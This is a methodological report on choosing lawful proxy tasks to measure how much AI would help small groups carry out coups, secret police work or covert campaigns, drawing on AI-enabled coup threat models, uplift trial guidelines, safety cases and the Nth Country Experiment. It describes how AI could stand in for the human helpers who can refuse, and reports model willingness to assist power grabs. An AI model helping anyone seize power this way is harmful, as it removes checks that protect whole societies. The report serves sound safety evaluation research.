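# Lawful proxy tasks for illegitimate operations in AI uplift experiments

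## Why these experiments need lawful proxies

An uplift experiment measures how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the ordinary tools they would otherwise use, an improvement called uplift. Researchers have run such experiments in fields as different as education and biosecurity. Some also want to measure uplift for activities that nobody may carry out, such as staging a coup, running a secret police force, or waging a covert campaign against a government's critics. Experimenters can't stage these activities, so they must instead measure a lawful activity that resembles one. This report calls the illegitimate activity the target operation and the lawful activity that stands in for it the proxy task, or proxy.

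### People who can refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sets out the argument behind the worry about coups. Even a dictator relies on soldiers to apply force, civil servants to carry out orders, and a broad workforce to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, so power stays spread across society to some degree. Sufficiently advanced AI would let a leader replace these people with systems loyal to one person, and the leader would no longer need anyone's agreement.

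On episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Davidson explained how this dependence works. Following Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, he describes a military coup as a contest over expectations. Soldiers want to end up on the winning side, so each watches what the others seem likely to do. The plotters capture the radio station, announce that the army is behind them, and count on the lack of open opposition to make the announcement credible. A tenth of the army may be enough if the rest cannot find out how their comrades feel.

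An executive coup is slower, with a sitting head of state removing the checks on the office one by one, for instance by filling the courts with loyalists. Davidson's main example is Venezuela. The leader needs supporters throughout and has to give them a justification they can rally behind, which rules out the most brazen moves. Helpers also matter after a takeover. Davidson recalls a case in Ghana where discontent spread so widely through society that the military rulers handed power back.

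Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar write about AI systems well beyond those of 2025, which would surpass the best human experts at strategic planning, persuasion, weapons development and cyber offence, and could control robots able to replace soldiers. They thought such systems plausible enough within five or ten years to deserve study. The funder Longview Philanthropy gives a similar account, under the name "coalition substitution", in its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, and considers it plausible that hard-to-reverse steps could come within five years.

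The argument contains two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that AI could do the helpers' work, and the second is that it would do so without their scruples. An uplift experiment provides evidence on only part of the first claim, since a trial with people at desks can't show what a robot army would do. But the argument matters even if AI replaces only some of the helpers. A leader who needs three hundred willing people instead of three thousand is already in a different position, and AI could bring that about well before it could replace everyone. Researchers can try to measure how far AI has progressed toward that reduction.

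### What an uplift experiment measures

AI uplift experiments are usually randomized controlled trials. The experimenter randomly assigns participants to work with or without the AI system. The two groups should therefore be similar on average in skill and motivation, so a difference in their results that is too large to be explained by chance can be attributed to the AI.

The group without AI must keep its normal tools. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) specifies web search and documentation, because a control group without these would make AI look more useful than it is. The paper also calls for a third condition in which the AI system does the task alone. Without it, researchers can't tell whether the people in the AI group contributed anything or just passed on the AI's answer.

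Their preferred summary is the uplift ratio:

$$U = \frac{\text{performance with AI}}{\text{performance without AI}}$$

If participants without AI process 20 case files in a day and participants with AI process 30, then U = 1.5. A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference, and a ratio below 1 means it lowered performance. When people without AI cannot do the task at all, the denominator is zero and the ratio has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning flag because AI has enabled people to do something they could not do without it.

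They recommend the ratio partly because it has no unit, which in their view allows comparison across quite different tasks. This seems too broad a claim, because a ratio is meaningful only if the underlying scale has a real zero, as a count of files does. A plan that judges give 4 points out of 5 is not twice as good as one they give 2. If the judges had numbered the same five grades from 11 to 15, the ratio for these two plans would fall from 2 to about 1.17. Many of the activities that might serve as proxies produce plans and reports that somebody has to grade, so this problem will come up often.

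A ratio also applies only to people like those who were tested. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), states and groups with similar resources may gain less from AI in relative terms because they start from a high level, but even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms. Lone actors gain mainly information and troubleshooting help, and still lack the expertise and means to carry out their plans. These differences matter for coups because the people Forethought considers most likely to attempt one are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. A trial on students with no relevant experience would be a poor guide to how much AI would help any of them.

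*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents that leading organizations use the word "uplift" in different senses. The research organization RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute tied it to bad actors and real-world harm. OpenAI rarely used the word, and when it did, it meant the improvement of one model version over another. Only RAND's sense fits a lawful proxy, because the people who carry out the proxy are not bad actors.

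### A few people against an organization

Most uplift experiments compare one person with AI to a similar person without it. Testing the argument about helpers requires a different comparison, because an uplift ratio doesn't show whether a few AI-assisted people can do what a large organization used to do.

Suppose five people with AI get twice as much done as five people without it, so that U = 2. If the work divides cleanly, as checking documents does, ten unassisted people would match them. If each extra person adds less than the one before, because of meetings and handovers, it would take more than ten. For example, if output grows with the square root of headcount, it would take twenty. If the job requires someone at forty different doors at the same time, five people cannot do it, even with AI.

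The experiment should therefore measure how many unassisted people a small team with AI can match. It would need at least a small team with AI, a team of the same size without AI, and a large organization without AI. This too is an illustration, not a design from the literature. The small team without AI is easy to overlook, but it is necessary because small groups sometimes outperform large ones without the help of any technology. Without that comparison, researchers would wrongly attribute such a result to AI.

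For the coup argument, an experimenter would also want to record how many outsiders still had to cooperate and how much each of them had to know. A team of five that plans a supply operation brilliantly and then hires two hundred drivers still depends on people who can refuse, in this case the drivers. The baseline for comparison should be smaller than the whole state, because, as Forethought notes, coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

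### Why nobody can run the real thing

The operations in question are mostly illegal, but some are not. A military coup breaks the law, but an executive coup proceeds partly by changing it, and the loyalist judges may all hold valid appointments. The candidate rules for legitimate AI use in *AI-Enabled Coups* suggest a better test than legality. Under these rules, AI in government should serve the public and the official role of the institution, not the private or political benefit of a person or party. AI in a company should not help executives escape the oversight of their board or shareholders.

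As a working definition, adapted from one for AI systems, an operation is illegitimate when the people running it seek or use power in breach of the rules that bind them, or by disabling the people and institutions whose job is to check them. Hard cases will remain, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar regard them as unavoidable even for a rule as simple as "obey the law".

On this definition, an operation is illegitimate because of its purpose and lack of authority. Much of the daily work is ordinary, which is why a lawful proxy is possible. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) offers some support for this. It compares AI systems and reports that design and deployment choices that further authoritarian practices, such as pooling personal data on a mass scale and taking over administrative infrastructure, recur across different types of political regime. It also reports that these features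 do not necessarily depend on accurate or advanced AI, so an uplift experiment on the newest model could miss harm that cruder systems already make possible.

If researchers ran the target operation itself, a trial coup could overthrow a government, and even a failed one could get people killed. A trial secret police would have to frighten real people. In most countries, plotting to overthrow the government is a grave crime, and a research purpose would not excuse it. Volunteers could consent to play the conspirators, but the people those volunteers would deceive, watch or detain could not consent in advance, because asking them would destroy the secrecy that the experiment is supposed to include.

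A paper exercise avoids most of this but creates another problem, because a very good result would be a usable plan. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend registering sensitive uplift studies in restricted-access repositories because of this sort of danger. For harmful tasks, they generally advise using proxies that approximate the capability of concern and remain ethically acceptable. They concede that performance on a proxy does not always predict real-world results.

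### Seven kinds of work

A coup or a covert campaign involves different jobs, and a lawful activity may closely resemble some of them and not resemble others at all. Dividing the operation into functions makes it easier to compare with lawful activities. The seven functions below are not an established taxonomy, and someone else might reasonably divide the operation differently. The examples all come from an imagined military coup.

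| Function | Example |
|---|---|
| Intelligence gathering | Finding out which commanders would stay in their barracks |
| Planning | Deciding whether to take the radio station before the ministries |
| Persuasion and recruitment | Winning over a hesitant colonel |
| Logistics | Getting trucks and fuel to the right gate before dawn |
| Money and administration | Paying the troops and keeping the ministries open the next day |
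| Secrecy | Keeping the date from the security service |
| Enforcement | Holding a building against people who want it back |

The functions overlap. For example, the colonel, once recruited, also provides intelligence. Secrecy is more a requirement for all the other functions than a separate one, and it depends on headcount more directly than they do, because any helper could leak the plan. If AI replaces helpers in planning or logistics, it also improves secrecy, even if it gives no advice on secrecy.

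Measuring tasks separately matters because AI is unlikely to help equally with all of them, and an average would hide the differences. A team might plan five times faster with AI but be no better at holding a building, and holding the building may decide the outcome. Biosecurity researchers face the same difficulty. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends that evaluators measure information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure separately, and report uplift for each type of user.

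### What researchers have published

Searches of research preprints and the wider web up to December 2026 found no experiment that uses a lawful proxy to measure how much AI would help with a power grab, though one may be unpublished or the searches may have missed it. The nine trials of harmful tasks in Vaccaro and colleagues' table all concern cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats rather than power grabs, and the table lists teams as participants in only one of them.

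*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) describes existing work on people who use AI to seek power as "largely theoretical". Its own study is empirical, but it measures whether models are willing to help, not how useful their help is. The researchers sent 24 language models 576 requests for help with shifting power, along with a set of control requests. The models refused 3.1% of requests in which the user would gain power at nobody's expense and 23.6% of those in which the user would take it from someone else. The refusal rate reached 41.3% when the power would be taken from a whole society.

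So more than half of the requests to take power from a society got some help. The study doesn't show how useful that help was, because each request was a single message that named no method, and the graders counted partial assistance as help. The coup argument assumes that AI would have few scruples, and the study bears on that assumption but not on how capable AI is.

Funders have shown interest in the wider problem. The careers organization 80,000 Hours, in *Extreme power concentration*, calls it one of the world's most pressing problems, though it is highly uncertain about the problem's scope and possible solutions. Longview Philanthropy invited proposals until July 2, 2026, with typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year. Its twelve priority areas include secret loyalties in AI systems, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Uplift experiments are not listed, though one might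 have fitted under "foundational research", which includes threat modelling. The call lists no grantees. It also excluded proposals aimed at influencing elections, which would probably have ruled out a trial that gave AI to one side in a live campaign.

Other efforts are further from experiment, and their descriptions don't mention trials with human participants. The Future of Life Institute lists a project to build a risk index of how AI enables the concentration of power under all types of government. Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)* offered funding and advice to people who wanted to work on the problem, with a deadline of February 1, 2026. Formation Research, a startup research organization, works on totalitarianism, coups and the lock-in of power. The founder's profile at the research programme MATS, *Alfie Lamerton*, describes a focus on governance measures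 that draw on technical verification methods.

Cost may explain part of the gap. Twenty teams of five people, half of them with AI, working for two weeks at $50 an hour would take 8,000 hours and cost $400,000, well within the range of a Longview grant. A large organization of two hundred people would cost $800,000 for the same two weeks and supply a single observation, so ten such organizations would cost $8 million. These figures are illustrative, but they give an experimenter a strong reason to look for organizations that already exist and pay their own staff.

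## How to judge a proxy

Comparing a small AI-assisted team with an existing company or relief agency would tell us about a coup or a secret police force only if the lawful work resembled the target operation in the ways that matter. Researchers who test AI for biological and cyber risks have the same problem, and several have tried to work out how close a proxy has to be and what they can conclude from it.

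### Construct and external validity

A test has construct validity if it measures what the researchers want to know about. It has external validity if its result also holds for other people, places and tasks. Suppose researchers want to know how much AI would speed up a secret police force's intelligence gathering, and they time volunteers sorting court records. If informers supply most of what the police know, the test has poor construct validity, because it leaves out the work of recruiting informers and getting them to talk. If the police do mostly read files, but they employ trained analysts and the volunteers are students, the weakness is in external validity.

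*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes two threats to construct validity in AI trials. In construct underrepresentation, the outcome measures only the part of the work that AI makes easier. A trial of coup planning that graded only the written plan would have this flaw, since language models write well and the document is a small part of a coup. In construct-irrelevant variance, AI raises the score through something other than the ability being tested, for example because graders reward long and fluent text.

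The guidelines also include a template for stating a result. The researcher names the participants, the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect and its margin of error, the comparison group and the period, and adds that any wider claim needs more evidence. An invented example is "Among 100 graduate students who sorted court records for two weeks, access to an AI system raised the number of correctly sorted records by 50%, give or take 15 points, compared with web search." Applying this result to secret police sorting their files would take a separate argument.

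Part of that argument concerns the direction of error, meaning whether the proxy makes AI look more or less useful than it would be in the target operation. Suppose an operation takes 100 hours of work without AI, 60 for planning and 40 for guarding a building. AI makes the planning five times faster but doesn't help with the guarding. A proxy that consists only of planning gives an uplift ratio of 5. With AI, the whole operation takes 12 + 40 = 52 hours, a ratio of about 1.9, so the proxy makes AI look more useful than it is. A proxy that consists only of guarding would give a ratio of 1, which makes AI look less useful than it is.

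An imperfect proxy can be informative if researchers know whether it overstates or understates uplift. If they can show that the planning exercise leaves out only work that AI helps with less, they can treat 5 as an upper limit.

### A similarity score for tasks

Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring the resemblance between tasks with a number instead of judging it by intuition. They score each task on 18 dimensions, using values between 0 and 1 in their worked example. They present the scheme as an example and leave the choice of dimensions to experiments and consultation with experts.

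| Group | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Cognitive | Complexity, expertise, type of reasoning, time horizon |
| Domain knowledge | Programming, chemistry, biology, physics, social engineering, materials |
| Resources | Tools, breadth of information, coordination, materials |
| Risk | Detectability, reversibility, potential scale, immediacy |

From the scores of a proxy *p* and a target *t* they calculate a similarity *S*, in which each dimension *i* has a weight *w* that reflects its importance in the field:

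$$S(p,t)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i\,t_i}{\left|\sum_i w_i\,p_i\right|\left|\sum_i w_i\,t_i\right|}$$

A second formula turns similarity into the probability that the proxy is valid. It is a logistic curve, which always stays between 0 and 1:

$$P(\text{valid}\mid S)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 S)}}$$

The constant β₀ sets the probability at zero similarity, and β₁ sets how steeply it rises as similarity increases. To estimate both, researchers would assemble many pairs of proxy and target tasks, measure uplift on both tasks and calculate the similarity of each pair. They would then check whether uplift on the proxies correlates with uplift on the targets. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a minimum correlation of 0.25 for a valid proxy.

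Their worked example comes from biosecurity. The target task is to write a plan for acquiring biological materials that have both peaceful and harmful uses. The proxy is to design a protocol for making a harmless but structurally similar protein from mail-order materials. They report a similarity of 0.78. With the values they assumed for illustration, β₀ = 0.75 and β₁ = 1.59, the curve gives a 0.88 probability that the proxy is valid.

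### Recomputing the biosecurity example

The paper prints all 36 scores but not the weights, so a reader can't reproduce the 0.78. Ordinary cosine similarity, a standard measure of how alike two lists of numbers are, needs no weights:

$$\cos(p,t)=\frac{\sum_i p_i\,t_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i t_i^2}}$$

For scores like these, cosine similarity runs from 0, when the tasks have no features in common, to 1, when their features are in the same proportions. The printed scores give an overall similarity of 5.42 / √(5.48 × 6.56), or about 0.90. The similarity is about 0.99 on the 14 dimensions outside the risk group, but about 0.65 on the four risk dimensions.

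| Risk dimension | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Reversibility | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Potential scale | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Immediacy | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The two profiles are nearly opposite, but both average 0.55, so even a separate average for risk would show no difference between them. If the labels are read naturally, the harmless task is easy to detect and undo, and the dangerous one is neither.

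Any ethical proxy for a power grab will differ from a real one in secrecy and permanence. Plotters need to stay hidden beforehand and be hard to dislodge afterwards, whereas an experiment is acceptable largely because it is open and reversible. Proxies will therefore tend to match best on the dimensions that matter least. A similarity score averaged over all dimensions can hide this, so researchers should report each group of dimensions separately.

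Giving the risk dimensions more weight would lower the total. In a standard weighted cosine, weighting each of them a little under five times as heavily as each of the remaining dimensions gives 0.78. Many other sets of weights would give the same number, so this doesn't show which ones Vaccaro and colleagues used.

The result of the printed formula also depends on the overall size of the weights, because they appear once in the numerator and twice in the denominator. If all 18 weights are equal and add up to 1, the similarity of the two tasks is 1.08. If every weight is 1, it is 0.06, although the tasks and the relative importance of the dimensions are the same. With the weights that add up to 1, the proxy's similarity to itself is 1.22. The weighted cosine would avoid both problems, because it doesn't change when all the weights are scaled equally and always gives 1 for identical tasks.

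The illustrative curve makes the problem worse because it is so flat. It gives a 68% chance that the proxy is valid at zero similarity and only 91% at perfect similarity. The similarity of 0.65 from the risk dimensions alone gives 86%. Almost any proxy would look acceptable on this curve, so we can learn very little about this one from the 0.88. Real data might produce a much steeper curve.

The dimensions would have to change for power grabs. Five of the six kinds of domain knowledge are programming, natural science or materials, and coordination gets a single score. No dimension records how many people must cooperate, whether they know what they are part of, or whether an opponent is trying to stop them. An experimenter could start from the seven functions and score how much of each a proxy contains.

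### Checking a proxy without the target

Even a well-designed score needs to be tested against results, but Vaccaro and colleagues give two inconsistent standards for this test. The standard in their main text is an R² above 0.25 on new tasks, which means that proxy results must explain more than a quarter of the variation in target results. The standard in their appendix is a correlation of 0.25. In a simple linear prediction, R² is roughly the square of the correlation, so a proxy could meet the appendix standard by explaining about 6% of the variation. Meeting the main-text standard would take a correlation of about 0.5.

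The protocol also computes only one correlation across all the pairs, but the logistic curve requires a verdict on each pair. Measuring uplift once on a proxy and once on its target gives a single point, which is too few for a correlation. Researchers could close this gap by testing every pair with several AI systems or several groups of participants, at several times the cost.

Even a perfect correlation between uplift on a proxy and uplift on the target would not show whether the proxy overstates or understates AI's usefulness. Suppose three AI systems have uplift ratios of 2, 3 and 4 on the proxy and 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 on the target. The correlation is 1, but the proxy overstates the uplift from all three systems. For a decision about power grabs, the size of the uplift matters at least as much as the ranking of the systems.

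The greatest obstacle is that the protocol requires measuring uplift on the target task, which researchers can't do when the target is a coup. As a partial answer, Vaccaro and colleagues propose validating the proxy first on similar tasks that researchers are allowed to measure, and only then extending the finding to less similar ones. For instance, researchers could check whether uplift in auditing companies predicts uplift in tax audits, and then in customs investigations. This would expose a poor proxy early, but it can't show whether the finding extends to an illegitimate target, because every task tested is lawful and the results provide no evidence on whether lawfulness itself changes uplift.

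The approach builds on research about teams. *The Task Space* (Hu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) described 102 laboratory tasks by 24 features, such as whether a task has a demonstrably correct answer and whether a group can usefully split it up. In the study, 1,231 people did 20 of these tasks, alone or in groups of three or six. Depending on the task and its difficulty, groups did anywhere from three times worse to 60% better than the best individual. So when an experiment compares a small team with a large organization, the choice of proxy may determine whether extra people help at all.

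Hu and colleagues used 15 of the tasks to predict how much people would benefit from working in a group on the other five, and their model made smaller errors than one based on traditional task categories. According to MIT Sloan's *How can managers best design teams and tasks?* (2026), the nature of the task accounts for about 40 to 43% of the variation in that benefit. So task features can predict results on new tasks well enough to be useful. But the study measured the benefit of group work, not of AI, and its tasks were short and self-contained.

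Tasks that looked alike also produced different results. Making words from a set of letters and writing advertisements both call for creativity, but groups beat their best member only at making words. Hu and colleagues attribute this to ease of checking, since anyone can confirm that a word is valid, whereas a group can argue endlessly about whether an advertisement is appealing. Abdullah Almaatouq, who co-wrote both this study and the uplift paper, told MIT Sloan that managers shouldn't assume a finding transfers between tasks that seem similar.

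An older experiment shows that even a small difference between a proxy and the real task can make the proxy misleading. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) examined a method then common in research on AI systems that explain their advice. Researchers asked people to predict what the AI would decide, and used the answers to estimate how well people would make decisions with its help. Buçinca and colleagues ran both tasks with the same 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. In the proxy, 183 people predicted whether the AI would judge a meal to be above a certain fat content. In the real task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with a recommendation and an explanation from the AI. The explanation was either a set of similar meals or a list of ingredients.

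People preferred different explanations in the two versions. In the proxy, 62% preferred the AI that showed similar meals, but in the real task 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients. The proxy also showed no difference in accuracy between the explanations. In the real task, when the AI was wrong, people who saw similar meals answered correctly 63% of the time, compared with 48% for people who saw ingredients. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

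Buçinca and colleagues think their two tasks gave different results because they required different amounts of attention. People have to study an AI's explanation to predict its decision, but they can judge a meal by accepting the AI's recommendation. Similarly, if participants in an uplift experiment check AI advice more carefully than plotters would, the proxy could make AI look more useful than it would be in a coup. Plotters may not check everything even with their lives at stake, since Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people rely on mental shortcuts even in medical diagnosis. Experimenters should therefore let participants decide how closely to read the AI's output, and record how often they accept its mistakes.

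### Experience from uplift trials

For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run AI uplift trials or were running them in mid-2025. Seven of the 16 studies they discussed dealt in some way with worst-case misuse. Several interviewees worried about realism. One, who was working on a cybersecurity trial, doubted that its laboratory environments were enough like real networks, and thought that if they weren't, nobody would have reason to care about the measured uplift.

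Researchers should also limit how realistic they make a proxy. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that safe tests can't perfectly reproduce settings such as classified networks, and argues that evaluators shouldn't try to make them do so, given recent failures to contain models under test. A proxy for a power grab should reproduce the features that could change how much AI helps. For example, a logistics exercise might need an opponent who blocks roads, but it doesn't need fake uniforms.

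A second concern was that a trial has to limit what participants may do. Real attackers can choose among many routes, and an experiment that allowed all of them would be impossible to run or score. One interviewee warned that finding no uplift on the chosen route doesn't rule out uplift on the others. The problem is severe for coups, because plotters may use troops, courts, emergency powers or blackmail, and AI might help a lot with one of these and hardly at all with another.

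The choice of participants also affects how good a proxy is. Paskov and colleagues report that researchers often can't recruit the people they most want to study, so they use students, professionals or experts with different motives and constraints. Cost has the same effect in harmless fields. Practising lawyers are easier to recruit than generals or heads of state, but one researcher who studied legal work recruited law students because lawyers were too expensive.

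Using volunteers in place of real plotters could bias measured uplift in either direction. A determined plotter would put more effort into learning to use the AI and getting around its refusals, which suggests that ordinary volunteers understate uplift. But a plotter without AI would also work harder than a volunteer, which raises the baseline. The effect of experience with AI is easier to judge. One interviewee expected little uplift among complete novices but thought they might succeed at the same task after six months of learning the tools. If so, a trial on novices would understate how useful AI would be to plotters who had time to prepare.

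Experimenters can partly judge a proxy before a trial starts. An interviewee suggested asking experts in the field, study designers and the people who will use the results how good the proxy is, and registering in advance what they think each result would mean. For a power-grab proxy, the panel might include historians of coups and former intelligence officers. The experimenter could ask them what they would conclude if five people with AI did as well as fifty without it. If they would conclude nothing, the experimenter can avoid the cost of running the trial.

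### Ruling out and ruling in

Safety researchers mostly use proxies to show that an AI system is not dangerous. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sets out the standard form of this inability argument. A team of testers works out how someone could use an AI system to cause unacceptable harm, then designs proxy tasks that any system capable of carrying out those strategies could also do. If the system fails these tasks even after developers have trained it on them, the developers can argue that it is too weak to be dangerous. The argument also requires the testers to be about as good as real users at thinking of harmful strategies.

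In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out that failure at a proxy rules out success at the dangerous task only if the proxy is necessary for that task. For example, someone who can't lift 50 kilograms can't lift 100, so failing the lighter lift rules out the heavier one. Passing it proves little, because many people who can lift 50 kilograms can't lift 100. Failing it also stops being conclusive if the person can use a pulley for the heavier lift. Barnett and Thiergart note that an unexpected path to the dangerous result breaks the argument in the same way.

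Lawful proxies are especially prone to this problem because the law itself can make a task harder. Suppose a small team fails to compile a reliable list of a city's political organizers from public records. A head of state could order the phone company to hand over its data, and a secret police force could beat the names out of somebody. The lawful version is easier than the target because nobody tries to stop the team, but it is also harder because the team has to respect people's rights. A failure rules out the target operation only if whatever stopped the team would also stop people who ignore the rules.

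A failure to find *uplift* is even weaker evidence. If people with AI and people without it both score 95% on an easy proxy, the uplift ratio is 1 because the task left little room for improvement. AI might still make a large difference on a harder target that unaided people can't manage. A ratio near 1 therefore doesn't rule out that an AI-assisted team could carry out the target operation. To rule that out, researchers have to show that the team's performance falls short of what the operation requires.

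They also need to know what level of performance would be worrying. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) propose a safety argument about whether AI could raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in carrying out cyberattacks. To measure both levels, they would have people of each kind attempt the proxy tasks with only web search. The equivalent for power grabs is to measure how large organizations of several sizes score on the proxy tasks. Without those scores, nobody can convert a small team's result into a number of helpers.

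Goemans and colleagues also recommend starting with the simplest ways of causing harm, reasoning that a system unable to help with those is unlikely to help with more sophisticated ones. The simplest power grab may be administrative rather than military. An official who already controls a tax office or a licensing board could pressure opponents with far less help than a coup requires, so a proxy for that kind of administrative work might be a better place to begin.

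The people who choose the proxy may have an interest in the result. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to pick tasks at which their AI system does badly. In research on power grabs, researchers could be tempted to pick tasks at which the system does well, since a striking result attracts attention and funding. In both cases, it helps if outsiders review the choice of proxy before anyone has seen the results.

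Sample size limits what a failure can prove. If ten AI-assisted teams all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because at that rate ten failures in a row would happen one time in twenty. A 26% success rate would still be a serious concern if the real operation were overthrowing a government. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern (for example, a ratio of 5). They also object to reports of "no significant difference" that don't show the effect to be small.

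*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about the impact of AI, because false alarms in a young field set bad precedents. At that threshold, chance alone would produce so large a difference less than once in 200 trials. Vaccaro and colleagues accept the usual threshold of 0.05 and warn that strict corrections can hide real risks. The two recommendations guard against opposite mistakes, and both matter in a trial of power-grab proxies. Researchers should probably meet the stricter threshold before they announce that AI lets a small team replace an organization, and have a larger sample before they announce that it doesn't.

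Success on a proxy is harder to interpret than failure. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (Righetti, 2024) describes how biological tests have moved from factual questions to laboratory problems and then to practical work with novices. At each stage, failure suggests that the AI is probably safe, but after a success people can still object that a real weapon would be harder. Righetti proposes working backwards from a test that would convince most people. Non-experts would get $50,000, a garage-style laboratory and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with AI and half with only the internet. This design is valuable because the participants have to do everything themselves, including finding the protocol and buying the equipment.

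A power grab has no obvious counterpart to the harmless virus. A proxy can include several functions of an operation, but success at most of them doesn't imply success at the whole. Suppose an operation needs seven functions and the proxy tests six. If an AI-assisted team has an independent 90% chance of succeeding at each of the six, its chance of succeeding at all six is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Its chance of completing the whole operation could be anywhere from 0 to 53%, depending on the untested seventh function.

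A successful proxy can still support narrower claims about individual functions. Sorting intercepted letters for a secret police force is much the same work as sorting letters for a court case, so a team that does the court work quickly with AI could very likely do the police work too. Such claims are probably the most that a lawful proxy can prove.

### When a proxy covers only part of the work

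Evaluators who make claims about single functions still have to work out how to combine them. CSIS recommends that they report which bottleneck an AI system removes and which human interventions and physical constraints remain. The remaining constraints matter in an invented example of a covert operation with 1,000 staff. One proxy shows that with AI, 30 people can do the reading and sorting that used to take 600. Another shows that 90 people can do the administration that used to take 300. The other 100 staff are enforcers, and neither proxy covers their work.

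| Work | Staff without AI | Staff with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and sorting | 600 | 30 |
| Administration | 300 | 90 |
| Enforcement | 100 | Unknown; assumed 10 to 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 130 to 220 |

If AI could reduce the enforcers to between 10 and 100, the operation would need 130 to 220 people, a reduction by a factor of 4.5 to 7.7. Extrapolating from the reading proxy alone would give a factor of 20 and imply that 50 people could run the whole operation, fewer than half the 120 still needed for reading and administration. In this case the proxy clearly overstates the reduction, because it covers the work AI helps with most.

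The range depends on the assumption about the enforcers, which no experiment supports. If robots replaced all of them, the total would be 120. If the operation needed extra guards to protect its computers, the total could exceed 220. Adding the three groups also assumes that they don't affect one another, although an operation with fewer employees has less payroll to administer and fewer people to watch for disloyalty. Experimenters could test for such effects by having one team do both the reading and the administration.

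The enforcers are a tenth of the original staff, but if AI can't replace any of them, they make up 45% of the staff that remains. They are also the people most likely to face a crowd and refuse an order to shoot, so the argument about helpers depends more on them than on the 600 readers. Even a rough proxy for enforcement would therefore be more useful than a precise one for reading. Suppose 30 readers are estimated to remain, but the true number could be anywhere from 15 to 60. Measuring reading perfectly would narrow the estimate of the total by 45 people, compared with 90 for enforcement.

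## Weapons programmes imitated by small government teams

The US government twice gave a small team work normally done by a state weapons programme. In the Nth Country Experiment of 1964 to 1967, newly qualified physicists designed an atomic bomb on paper. In Project BACUS (also spelled BACHUS or Bacchus), which ran in 1999 and 2000, microbiologists and engineers set up a germ factory and grew harmless bacteria in it. Neither project had AI or a comparison group, so neither could measure uplift. But both provide some evidence of what a few people can do without AI, which researchers need to know to measure how much AI helps. The physicists made their task safe enough to try by stopping before the harmful step, while the germ team replaced the dangerous ingredient.

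### Three physicists and a committee

In the 1950s American intelligence analysts wondered which country would be the fourth to acquire nuclear weapons. After France became the fourth with a test in 1960, analysts began to write about an "Nth country", meaning any of the unknown number of states that might come next. In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons, set out to learn whether a few capable physicists could design a credible bomb from public sources alone (National Security Archive, 2025).

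It chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates and held temporary posts at Livermore. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) is the main record of their work and includes the rules, the team's own account and a critique by two Livermore physicists. In it, Selden recalled that he had crammed nuclear physics for his job interview and found it strange that the interviewer didn't mind how little he knew. He understood why only when he heard about the experiment.

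The rules required a bomb with a "militarily significant" yield, so that a few copies would give a small nation real influence in foreign affairs. A committee of laboratory staff acted as the country's support groups. The physicists could ask it for calculations, or propose an experiment and receive a hypothetical result. They also had to assume that any material could be made into any shape, which removed manufacturing and procurement from the exercise.

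The team could communicate with the committee only in writing, because an expert's raised eyebrow could have revealed that it was on the wrong track. Modern experimenters take similar care to keep hints from participants, but at Livermore this precaution slowed the work. The physicists spent much of their time wording questions, and early on they put some off for fear of looking foolish. They also could not defend their ideas in front of colleagues, which Frank considered a vital part of such work.

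Livermore had planned for one year, but the experiment lasted almost three. Since most of the team worked part-time, the total effort was about three person-years, a third of what "three physicists, three years" might suggest. Later accounts also disagree about the size of the team. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns Over the Ease of Nuclear Proliferation* (Burr, 2003) names only Dobson and Selden, but the 1967 record lists Pipkorn as working half-time until the end of 1965.

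Even three person-years may be more than the task required. The physicists chose the harder of the two basic types of bomb, partly because they found it a more appealing problem, and they believed they could have submitted a design for the easier type much sooner. In their critique, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain pointed out that a real government might care less about an appealing problem and more about quick results. A proxy for a power grab could likewise overstate the effort needed if volunteers devised an ingenious plan where real plotters would settle for a crude one.

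### How the laboratory judged the design

Nobody built the bomb, but in April 1967 Livermore put the design through a hypothetical test, using its own computer codes, which the team had never seen. Its experts could calculate roughly what a bomb would do. Researchers who study power grabs have no comparable test, because nobody can calculate, for example, whether a colonel will change sides.

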